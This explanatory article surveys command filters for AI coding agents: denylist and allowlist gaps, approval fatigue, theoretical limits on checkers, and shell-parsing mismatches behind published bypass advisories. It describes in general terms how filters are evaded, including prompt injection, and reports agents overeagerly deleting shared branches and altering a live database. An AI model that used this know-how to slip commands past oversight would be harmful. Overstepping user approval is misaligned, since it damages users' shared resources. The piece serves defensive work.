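# Command filters for AI agents and harmful actions split across steps

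## How an AI agent's commands are checked before they run

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools as well as write text. Programmers use agents to edit code, run tests and manage servers. An agent gets most of its abilities from the shell, a program that interprets typed commands and starts the programs they name. Shell commands can list the files in a folder, but they can also delete those files or send them to a stranger. Developers therefore put a command filter between the model and the shell. The filter checks the text of each proposed command and determines whether the shell may run it. How much harm the filter can catch depends on how much is visible in the text of a single command.

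### From the model to the shell

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who connect the company's Claude models to the Bash shell, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to list the Python files in the current directory. The agent's software sends the model the user's request and tells it which tools are available. The model replies with a sentence for the user and a structured block that names the tool, `bash`, and the command, `ls *.py`. This block is a tool call, a request for the software to carry out one action. The command has not run yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The software takes the command out of the block, passes it to the shell and adds the output (here two file names) to the conversation. The model then requests another command or gives its answer.

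OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, goes through the same cycle. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) calls the software around the model the "harness" and notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The filter is ordinary code in the harness, outside the model. It runs after the software has extracted the command and before the shell receives it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts, but Anthropic points out that it cannot change what the software allows. One drawback is that the filter checks the command before the shell has interpreted it, so the text it checks can differ from what the program receives. A harmless example is `ls *.py`, where the shell replaces `*.py` with the names of the matching files before `ls` starts.

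The sample filter in *Bash tool* is very simple. It splits the command into words, checks that the first is on a list of nine permitted programs, and rejects the command if any later word is a symbol that chains commands together. Our example passes this check. Anthropic describes the check as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and recommends running the whole session in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files, network and programs a process can reach.

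### Refuse, allow, ask

Commercial agents use longer lists and more of them. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the usual arrangement as three lists. The software first checks a command against the denylist, a list of patterns, and refuses it if it matches one. It then checks the remaining commands against the allowlist, another list of patterns, and runs any that match without further review. All other commands make up the ask-list, which nobody has to write out, and go to an evaluator for a decision. The evaluator is usually the user, who answers a yes-or-no prompt, though some agents now use a second language model instead.

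Products differ from this model mostly in how they handle a command that matches two rules. Suppose a user of Git, the program that records versions of code, writes one rule to ask before every Git command and another to allow the command that reports the state of the files. Claude Code applies its rules in the order refuse, ask, allow, and Anthropic notes that a more specific rule gets no priority, so the user sees a prompt. Docker Agent checks allow rules before ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*, so it runs the command without asking. Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule, as OpenAI's *Rules* explains, so it also prompts the user. OpenCode, an open-source agent, keeps a single ordered list in which the last match wins (OpenCode's *Permissions*), so the result depends on which rule the user wrote second. A developer who moves the same rules from one product to another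 may therefore get different results.

The tools also differ in how they handle a command that no rule matches. OpenCode asks for approval, but in practice a rule nearly always matches, because every agent starts with a base policy that allows everything except reading certain files likely to hold secrets. In Docker Agent, the result depends on the session's safety mode, which can range from asking about every call to running them all.

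Claude Code adds other checks to its lists. Anthropic describes six steps for developers who build on it: custom scripts called hooks, refusal rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a request to the developer's own application for a decision. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in a permission mode called auto mode, where a classifier (a second model) checks most of the commands that would previously have produced a prompt. Explicit ask rules still produce a prompt.

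### Four causes of a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons an agent might propose a harmful command.

One risk is overeagerness. The agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it came across. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness.

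An honest mistake is different because the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it may believe that a shared resource is a test copy or that somebody else's branch is its own.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file it is about to send.

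The last cause is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment before release.

A single filter is used against all four because the defence is always to block the action. A command that wipes a database has the same text and effect whether zeal, confusion or an attacker produced it. Checking actions is convenient because the filter can block that command without any information about the agent's motives.

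The cause of a harmful command does affect how well the filter works. An overeager agent will generally write a command in its usual form, which the denylist was written to catch, but an attacker can choose a different form. Chen and Lin assume an adversary who has read the entire denylist and can dictate what the agent proposes. This is more plausible than it sounds, since developers often store these lists in the same repository as their code. A list good enough for accidents may therefore be poor against attacks. Vendors largely acknowledge this limit. Docker says its permissions help prevent accidental operations and should not serve as a security boundary against untrusted agents. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two causes for which it had real examples.

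Overeager commands are also hard to filter. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting the copies on the shared server. This was correct if the user meant those copies, but a destructive mistake if they meant only the ones on their own machine. The command is the same in both cases, so matching it against patterns can't distinguish them, which is one reason to use an evaluator.

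### Approval fatigue

The evaluator is usually a person, and people who face many permission prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Chen and Lin, using the earlier figure, argue that an ask-list whose users approve nearly everything has become a second allowlist. The denylist is then the main safeguard, since any command it doesn't refuse will probably run.

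Still, a high approval rate doesn't show that people review commands carelessly. Most prompts are probably for safe and routine commands, as Anthropic itself says, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. How often people approve dangerous commands matters more, and Hossain and colleagues measured this separately. In their experiment, 20 of the 80 volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. These volunteers approved 110 of 120 harmless requests (91.7%) and 66 of 120 unsafe ones (55%).

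Now apply those rates to a working day on which one prompt in a hundred is dangerous. The overall approval rate comes to 91.3%. A reviewer who treated harmless requests the same way but caught every dangerous one would score 90.8%. Half a percentage point separates someone who misses more than half of the danger from someone who misses none of it, and no published approval rate could show which of them is at the keyboard. (In the experiment half of all requests were unsafe, which ought to have made the volunteers more suspicious than a developer at work, so the real figure could be worse than 55%.)

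Anthropic supports its view that many users click by reflex by noting that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. This is suggestive, but people reject plans because they dislike the design as well as because the plans are unsafe. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, discussed further in the section on AI reviewers, bears more directly on this.

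Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. Most prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases approval was automatic, often because the user had turned prompting off. In 31 cases, some of which must also be among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

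More detailed approval prompts reduce unsafe approvals but take longer to answer. When Hossain and colleagues gave another group the exact details of the action, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps, unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 32.5%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 39. At that rate, a hundred prompts would take about an hour, and users will not spend that long on them.

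*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that sending the reviewer more actions to approve can be less safe than sending fewer. The result involves no human reviewers, but it is consistent with how users write rules to stop approval prompts when too many pile up.

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a test command, it offers "yes", "no" and a "don't ask again" option, which Anthropic says saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written an allow rule for shell commands by hand by June 2026. It found that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, which have much the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with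 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A saved rule treats even a single approval as a stable preference, so a "yes" given out of fatigue still applies in later sessions.

The automatic rules therefore have to do more of the checking. The denylist has to stop harmful commands in prompts the user no longer reads, and as the allowlist grows, fewer commands reach the user at all. The alternative is an AI reviewer, which has its own drawbacks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't inspect and have little control over. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules so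 that the commands they cover reach the classifier, but narrower rules still apply before the classifier does.

### Three different problems

When a rule lets a harmful command through, it is worth asking which of three things went wrong, because they call for different repairs.

A denylist blocks only the commands someone thought to include. It may miss others, because a modern operating system has many programs and several can often do the same job. A longer list would fix this, at least in principle.

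A command may also do something that its text doesn't show. Chen and Lin point out that a rule matches a command's written form, but the command's effect is determined only when it runs. The asterisk in `ls *.py` was a harmless example, but the setup script with unread contents could do damage. Adding more patterns helps little, because the operation may already be on the list but not appear in the text under that name. Anthropic says that a refusal rule in Claude Code covers the form of a command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". To do better, the check has to establish what will actually run, or something else has to limit the command while it runs.

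Finally, the harm may exist only across several commands, in which case even a complete list and a perfect understanding of each command would not be enough. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are evident from the proposed action itself, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier events. In their example, the agent asks to send its file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The action violates the user's prohibition because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier.

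A list of rules is a per-call check, which means it judges each tool call without memory of earlier ones. The effects of earlier commands can persist on the computer, however. Some agents use one long-lived shell, in which the working directory and variables carry over between commands. Claude Code starts a separate process for each command, and Anthropic notes that variables set in one are gone by the next, but files stay on the disk. A later command can therefore use what an earlier one left behind, and a filter that checks each command separately cannot connect the two.

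## Why lists of forbidden and permitted commands leave gaps

A denylist is meant to prevent certain effects, but it can only list commands. To stop an agent from reading the file that holds a project's passwords, someone has to write patterns for particular programs, and an ordinary Linux system has more than two hundred programs that can print a file. Allowlists fail differently, by permitting a program that looks harmless but can do much more than its name suggests.

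### What it takes to block an operation

Chen and Lin define these terms precisely enough to test a denylist. A rule is a test on the text of a command, meaning the program's name and its arguments. An operation is a change in the state of the system, which they write as a function *o* that turns the state *s* before the command into the state *s′* = *o*(*s*) after it. Two commands that look nothing alike therefore perform the same operation if they have the same effect. (Printed output counts as part of the state, so reading a file is an operation too.)

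A denylist fully blocks an operation if it refuses every command that performs the operation, whatever the arguments. If it refuses only some of these commands, it blocks the operation incompletely. Chen and Lin give the example of a list from a public project whose rules each refuse one common text-viewing program when its argument is a file of settings and secrets. The list is evidently meant to stop the agent from reading those files, but other programs can also print them, so it blocks reading incompletely.

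A single omission is enough to fail this standard. It is appropriate when the threat is an attacker who has read the list, but too strict for measuring protection against accidents.

### A test of 1,709 denylists

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They looked at seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. They did not treat running code as a separate operation because it has no single effect to look for, though it can be detected indirectly when the code creates or deletes files.

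Their software, ShellSieve, gives a language model the documentation for each program on a standard Debian Linux system and asks which of the seven operations the program can perform by itself, and with what arguments. It then runs each suggestion in a sandbox and counts only those that work, so the model's mistakes can't inflate the count. To test reading, for example, it puts a random string in a file and checks that the string appears in the output. When a suggestion fails, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix the suggestion. ShellSieve applies the same procedure to the programs that a denylist names to find out which operations the list blocks. It then looks for other programs that perform those operations without matching a rule.

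Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked an operation did so incompletely, depending on the operation. The rate was above 46.2% for each of the three agents and above 44.4% at every level of project popularity. Projects with a thousand or more GitHub stars, the most popular group, did best on four of the seven operations, but only 11 of the lists came from them, so this is weak evidence that experienced teams write better lists. Chen and Lin found a gap in a vendor's list as well. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside allow rules for programs on a built-in list, and that list omitted a standard program that can run arbitrary code. They reported the omission to Anthropic.

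These rates are too low in one respect, because the model can't suggest every possible command and a list that passed may still have a gap. ShellSieve also tested commands only one at a time, and it didn't test network operations such as uploading a file, which matter a great deal if the worry is stolen data.

The rates may be too high because Chen and Lin inferred what the rule writers were trying to prevent from the rules, without asking them. They argue that rule writers who care about an operation will block at least one command that performs it, and that they keep their lists short so as not to obstruct ordinary work. Both assumptions are reasonable, but people also ban programs for other reasons. A developer might ban a text viewer because it waits for a keypress and hangs the session, and the study would count that rule as a failed attempt to keep files secret. The gaps are real, since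 each command did what ShellSieve recorded, but it is less certain how many of them the rule writers would mind.

There is also little other work to compare with Chen and Lin's paper. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, placed only two papers, including theirs, in its category for fragile policy enforcement.

### Ignorance, versatility and the cost of repair

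Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the missing commands. One is ignorance: authors leave out programs they have never heard of. If so, obscure programs should get past denylists more often than familiar ones. The researchers ranked programs by how many Debian users have them installed and found that the chance of getting past a list did rise as popularity fell. (They contradict themselves about deletion, describing it once as an exception and once as part of the pattern.)

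Another explanation is that someone writing a denylist may leave off a versatile program, despite knowing it can do harm, because the agent needs it for something else. The 35 programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that could perform only one, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.006). Chen and Lin take this as support for the explanation. But a program that performs four operations has four chances to get past a list, so the result shows that versatile programs are a problem for denylists without showing that anyone left them off on purpose.

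Chen and Lin reject the last explanation, that the dangerous ability is hidden behind a program's apparent purpose. They judged apparent purpose using the TLDR pages, which are short community-written summaries of common commands. Among programs whose summary mentions an operation, 40.1% could be used to get past a list that blocks that operation, compared with 5.7% of the others. They conclude that most of the missing commands are openly documented.

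I'd expect a gap of this kind in any case, because most programs whose summary doesn't mention deleting files can't delete files.

The percentages also don't show which group has more of the missing commands. Suppose 100 programs have a summary that mentions the operation and 900 do not. The list would then miss 40 programs in the first group (40.1%) and 51 in the second (5.7%), so more than half of the gaps would come from programs that can perform operations their summaries don't mention. Without the sizes of the two groups, the percentages give only weak support for rejecting that explanation.

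Different causes call for different repairs. If a list's writer didn't know about some commands, the obvious repair is to add them. To block reading fully, a list in the study needed 217 more commands on average. It needed 97 more to block writing files, 98 for creating them, 54 for deleting, and only 3 for changing permissions. The average list in the sample has about eight rules, so closing the gap for reading alone would make it many times longer, and the writer would have to revise it whenever someone installed new software.

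Finding the commands that a denylist misses takes little time or money. Chen and Lin's whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. Blocking those commands is harder because many of them have legitimate uses. A denylist that covered every program capable of printing a file would come close to banning the shell, and an agent restricted that way couldn't do much programming.

### When a permitted program can do almost anything

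Mistakes in an allowlist are more serious than gaps in a denylist, even though an allowlist seems safer because it starts from the commands a developer wants. A harmful command that matches the allowlist runs with no further review, while one that is missing from the denylist normally still goes to a user or a classifier.

It is hard to tell from a program's name what it can do. Many programs used to search or display files also have options that write a file or start another program, and some include a small programming language. A rule that permits such a program with any arguments permits all of this. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the checkers of eight coding agents and found that every one approved some commands that used supposedly read-only programs to write files or start other programs.

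The security firm Trail of Bits found the same problem in three popular agents and described it in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025). RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider gets a machine to run code of their choosing. The firm calls allowlists of "safe" commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". If developers forbid all options for these commands, the programs become useless. If they forbid only the dangerous options, they need a denylist again, and they have to know hundreds of dangerous options across many programs to write it.

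Users' own rules are often broader still. A rule that allows a whole programming language permits its interpreter to run any code, including code that deletes files or contacts a server. It is unclear how common such rules are, because Anthropic's figures in the previous section (5% allowed every command and 43% allowed a whole language) could be shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything; otherwise, about half did. Anthropic also reports that the share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

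These users aren't necessarily careless. A developer whose agent runs dozens of small Python scripts a day can either approve each one or write a single rule that allows them all. No rule based on the command's text could allow the harmless scripts and block the harmful ones.

Some products try to keep saved rules narrow. When an OpenCode user chooses "always allow", the software uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to work out how many words of the command identify the action, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents. Approving one Git commit then allows further commits, but not everything Git can do. In Claude Code, a general rule for a file-search program doesn't cover the options that delete files or run commands. Both measures help, but somebody still has to know which words and options matter. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, warns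 that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are "fragile".

Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defence. If that isn't possible, it advises developers to replace free-form commands with handlers, small pieces of code that each perform one task, such as searching for text. The model supplies only the search term, and the handler checks it and builds the command. The handler should also insert a separator that marks everything after it as data, because a program may otherwise mistake the search term for an option. Trail of Bits advises developers who do neither to cut their allowlists drastically. Handlers make a command's effects much easier to predict, but each new task needs new code, and the shell is useful to agents largely because it can handle tasks nobody planned for.

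### Why no checker can be exact

A more ambitious checker would work out what a command will do, regardless of its name. This is feasible for many simple commands, but not for every command that runs a program in a general-purpose language, because a theorem shows that no checker can correctly predict the behavior of all such programs.

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't, and an algorithm decides it by giving the right answer for every program in finite time. Rice's theorem concerns what programs return, but a program can delete a file without ever returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the actions a program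 takes.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a certain file. Take any program P and build a second program, Q, which first runs P in a simulation that can't touch the real file and then deletes the file. Q deletes the file if and only if P eventually finishes, so the checker's answer for Q would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

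Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above two for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. That was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote, so anyone could read the whole program in a minute and still not know whether to allow it.

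Pérez-Acle also shows that running a harmful program in isolation for long enough will reveal the forbidden action, but that no amount of running can prove in general that a program is harmless, because the action might come at the next step. No other kind of finite, checkable evidence can certify every harmless program without also certifying some harmful ones.

The gaps that Chen and Lin found came from missing entries in the lists, not from Rice's theorem, since software can match a list of text patterns perfectly. The theorem applies to attempts to replace the list with a clever enough analysis. It concerns the worst case among all possible programs, and Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum on how often a checker will be wrong in practice.

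Real computers impose time limits, so the question can always be answered by running the program in isolation until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. For ordinary programs, a short test may be enough. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat seven specific checkers that took shortcuts, including one that searched the code for the name of the forbidden action, the checkers were wrong every time. Random programs aren't a sample of what agents write, but the contrast fits the difference between an agent that makes mistakes and an attacker who plans around the filter.

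### Refusing what the checker can't analyse

A checker can still avoid approving anything harmful if it is free to refuse harmless programs as well. It approves what it can show to be safe and refuses the rest, including everything it doesn't understand. Engineers have long accepted this tradeoff. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that the type systems of programming languages reject some programs that would have run without trouble. The Linux kernel runs small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe. Similarly, when Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user for approval instead of treating the command as read-only.

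A checker that blocks everything forbidden can also block permitted work. Amer and colleagues prove that it must block infinitely many permitted outputs when no algorithm can decide the policy and the model can produce any text. The proof doesn't establish how many of those outputs anyone would want. Pérez-Acle measured the loss in very small model programs, using a simple rule that approves only programs containing no forbidden instruction. The rule approved 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Larger programs are more likely to contain a forbidden instruction that they never reach.

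Li built ShellPlan, a conservative checker for shell commands that accepts only a restricted part of the Bash language. It has a list of permitted options for about twenty common programs and a few Git subcommands, and it refuses any option not on the list. It runs approved commands itself instead of passing their text to a shell, which avoids the conflicting interpretations of a command that the next section describes. Under read-only rules, ShellPlan approved none of 4,174 attack cases, but it also refused 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands (7.5%).

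In a trial with ten models, agents completed 93 of 100 harmless tasks without a checker and 74 with ShellPlan. This overstates the usual drop, because 40 of the tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and those tasks account for 15 of the 19 lost. The six leading models mostly found another way to do the work, going from 60 completed tasks out of 60 to 56, while the four smaller ones fell from 33 out of 40 to 18. Limits set by the operating system also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), the strictest policy lowered the success rates of 12 coding agents by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points.

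ShellPlan's approval rate depends heavily on how an agent writes its commands. It approved 75% of the read-only steps in one collection of recorded coding sessions and none in another, where the agent began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li could probably fix this without weakening the checker, since changing directory and one unlisted program caused about 90% of the refusals across both collections.

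In Li's trial, nobody was available to approve refused commands, so a refusal was final. Most products would send the command to the user for approval, which brings back approval fatigue. A conservative checker that prompts too often can therefore lose much of the safety it gained by refusing.

ShellPlan's guarantee also covers only the programs whose options Li has described, and it holds only if they behave as described. A test runner can't be described this way, because it executes whatever code the project contains. When Li allowed one, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan approved had effects that the read-only rules prohibit, and all 44 came from running tests. Coding agents often run tests, so a developer has to trust the project's code or limit what it can do while it runs.

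## How shells rewrite commands and how disguised commands are detected

The lists in the previous section failed because an entry was missing or too broad. Even a filter with a perfect list can fail if it checks a command's original text, because shells rewrite many commands before running them. A class of published flaws in AI agents comes from filters that parse a command differently from the shell.

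### From typed text to a running program

POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems share, specifies the stages a shell goes through, in order, to process a line of text (The Open Group, 2024). Suppose a user has a folder called My Notes, has stored that name in a variable called `DIR`, and types `ls $DIR` to list the folder's contents.

The shell first splits the line into tokens, which are words and operators (symbols such as `>`, which sends output to a file). Here the tokens are two words, `ls` and `$DIR`. The text hasn't changed yet, because the standard requires each token to contain exactly the characters typed, including quotation marks. The shell then groups the tokens into commands.

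Next, the shell expands the command. It replaces variables with their values and a tilde with the user's home folder, and it does any arithmetic. If one command contains another, the shell runs the inner one and replaces it with its output. In the example, `$DIR` becomes `My Notes`.

The shell then splits the unquoted results of expansion at the spaces, a stage called field splitting. This turns `My Notes` into two arguments, so `ls` looks for one folder called My and another called Notes and finds neither. Typing `ls "$DIR"` keeps the name as one argument.

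After that, the shell replaces patterns such as `*.py` with the names of matching files, and finally removes the quotation marks the user typed. It connects any files the command reads from or writes to, and starts the program with the finished list of arguments. A command filter checks the text before the shell makes these changes, while the program receives the result.

Even the program name in a command can change when the shell expands it. Under the standard, the shell expands the first word of the command and takes the first piece of the result as the program's name. A filter that checks the first typed word against a list may therefore be checking a placeholder instead of the program's actual name.

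The result also depends on information that isn't in the command's text: the values of variables, the files in the current folder, and any aliases, which are abbreviations that users define for longer commands. For example, `ls $DIR` will list a different folder if somebody changes the value of `DIR`. An earlier command from the same agent can also change it, and the next section describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that depended on such a variable.

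A filter can't safely let the shell expand a command and then check the final text, because expansion can run commands embedded in the original before the filter sees the result. Scripts are harder still to check, because the shell runs each complete command before it splits the next one into tokens. An early line can define an alias that changes how the shell reads a later line, so the final form of the later line doesn't exist until the earlier one has run.

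### One text, two readings

An invented language shows the problem more simply than a real one. Suppose a library has a robot that takes one-line instructions. SHELVE and a title puts a book away, and PULP and a title destroys it. The robot's interpreter discards all digits, because an older model used them for shelf numbers. To protect its books, the library installs a checker that blocks every line containing the word PULP.

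Someone sends the line PU3LP ATLAS. The checker finds no match and passes it on. The robot drops the 3 and destroys the atlas. Adding PU3LP to the checker's list would help very little, because any number of digits can go anywhere in the word.

In the digits example, the checker counted characters that the robot ignored, but it can also make the opposite mistake and ignore characters that the robot acts on. Suppose the checker's author thought square brackets marked comments and made the checker skip them, while the robot carries out bracketed text as a second instruction. The checker would then pass SHELVE ATLAS [PULP DIARY] as a harmless line with a comment, and the robot would pulp the diary.

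Both machines work as specified, so testing the checker against its own specification would reveal no fault. The fault arises only when the two are combined, so finding it requires testing them together.

### The same problem on networks

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described both mistakes in network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of network traffic for signs of attack. Traffic travels in small units called packets. In what they call insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the destination computer rejects, and the extra material breaks up the pattern the monitor is searching for. In evasion, the destination accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. Ptacek and Newsham tried these attacks on four of the most popular products, and all four products were vulnerable.

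Ptacek and Newsham traced the failures to the monitor's position. It has to predict what another machine will do with each packet, and the packet doesn't contain enough information for that. For example, most operating systems would discard a packet with a bad checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data), but some older ones might not. A computer that has run out of memory also discards packets it would otherwise accept, and the monitor can't easily detect that the memory has run out.

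Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, divided these ambiguities by cause, and the division fits shells rather well. One cause is that a monitor may not implement the whole protocol, just as a command filter's parser may not handle some piece of shell grammar. A diligent programmer can fix both problems.

Machines may also interpret the same packets differently where the protocol's specification is loose. POSIX is loose in places too. It lets shells perform an extra kind of expansion before the standard ones without defining what it does, and it leaves the effect of several words "unspecified". A filter that correctly predicts how one shell will interpret a command can therefore be wrong about another shell.

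The remaining cause is missing information about what lies between the monitor and the destination, such as whether a packet will expire before it arrives. For a command filter, the missing information is the variables, files and aliases. Handley and colleagues regard these last two causes as more fundamental, because improving the monitor's analysis cannot supply information held elsewhere.

They proposed a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that removes the ambiguity before packets reach the monitor or the destination. For example, if a sender transmits the same stretch of data twice with different contents, the normaliser can overwrite the second version with the first. They identified more than 70 such corrections, some of which damage legitimate traffic. Raising a low limit on the number of machines a packet may pass through, for instance, makes the packet more likely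 to arrive but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that relies on packets expiring early.

In the library, a normaliser would delete the digits from each line and give the cleaned line to both the checker and the robot. Both must receive it, because if the checker cleaned only its own copy and sent the robot the original, the robot could act on a different line from the one that was checked.

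### The public record for AI agents

Security databases list several flaws of this kind in coding agents. They rate severity from 0 to 10, and 7 or more is high. Four of the entries concern Claude Code in 2025, and researchers at four outside organisations found those flaws.

In August and September of that year, OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) and *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025), two entries in an open database of software vulnerabilities, reported parsing errors that let an untrusted command run without the approval prompt. In November, OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) reported a flaw in how Claude Code identifies read-only commands, which it runs without asking. Claude Code misread the small language built into one of the programs it checked, so a command it took to be read-only could write files. The last of the four, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), described errors in parsing a shell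 variable and abbreviated options, which also defeated the read-only check.

Roo Code, an open-source agent, has had similar flaws. *CVE-2025-58370* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a parser that mishandled two ways of referring to variables. *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch*, an advisory from the security firm VulnCheck, credits Minqiang Gui with finding that Roo Code and Bash use different rules for where a word ends.

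*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five more advisories that appeared between October 13 and 16, 2026, only two of which concern command parsing. Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, classed part of a command as quoted data, but Bash turned that data into a command at run time. Roo Code deleted redirections (the instructions that send output to a file) from its copy of a command before comparing the copy with the allowlist. It deleted too much, so, as with the private copy in the library example, the text that Roo Code approved was different from the text that Bash ran.

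| Agent | Published | Cause | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | August 2025 | Error in parsing commands | 8.7 | 1.0.20 |
| Claude Code | September 2025 | Error in parsing commands | 8.7 | 1.0.105 |
| Roo Code | September 2025 | Variable references mishandled | 8.1 | 3.26.0 |
| Claude Code | November 2025 | One program's own language misread | 8.7 | 2.0.31 |
| Claude Code | December 2025 | Errors in parsing a variable and options | 8.8 | 1.0.93 |
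| Roo Code | 2026 | Disagreement about where a word ends | 7.7 | None |
| Mistral Vibe | October 2026 | Data became a command at run time | 8.8 | 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | October 2026 | Clean-up before checking changed the meaning | 8.8 | None |

The scores come from two versions of the scoring system, so a difference of a tenth of a point is not meaningful. They measure how severe an attack would be, not how many have happened. To exploit at least two of the Claude Code flaws, an attacker would first have had to get their own text into the model's input, which is called prompt injection.

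Some of these flaws were fixed before they were published. The one GitLab published in December 2025 had been fixed in version 1.0.93, an earlier release than the one that fixed September's flaw. Mistral released its fix on September 12, 2026, a month before the advisory. Users who update automatically were probably safe before they could have read about either problem. Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026, so nobody will repair the extension, though it still installs and runs.

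These flaws are hard to count because the databases file them under different headings. VulnCheck used "interpretation conflict", a standard category that describes the problem exactly. The others were filed under command injection, code injection or poor input validation, so a search for interpretation conflicts would find only one row of the table. The problem also extends beyond the products in the table. In June 2026 the security firm Adversa AI found that attackers could use a mismatch with Bash to defeat the command filters of ten out of eleven popular open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

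Two of the other October advisories cover flaws that an accurate parser would not have prevented, because the programs being started never passed through a command filter. JetBrains' Junie and Z.ai's ZCode could both start helper programs named in a project's own configuration files, and ZCode did so without asking as soon as the user opened the project. Both flaws scored 7.8. JetBrains has fixed Junie, but the advisory doesn't make clear whether Z.ai has fixed ZCode.

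### Making the filter and the shell agree

Simple filters search for patterns of characters and ignore quotation marks and nested commands. A parser that follows the shell's own grammar instead builds a syntax tree, which shows the words in each command and how commands are nested, so the filter can check every command. This addresses only the first of the three causes that Handley and colleagues listed, incomplete analysis. Mistral Vibe already used a Bash parser, and its tree described the text fairly well but was not a reliable guide to what Bash would do with it.

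A filter can handle the remaining cases by withholding approval whenever the final form of a word depends on something it doesn't know, however innocent the command looks. To approve `ls $DIR`, it would have to look up the variable's current value or ask the user. Agents constantly use variables and embedded commands for good reasons, so most of the commands it refuses are ordinary work. Li's ShellPlan makes the same tradeoff.

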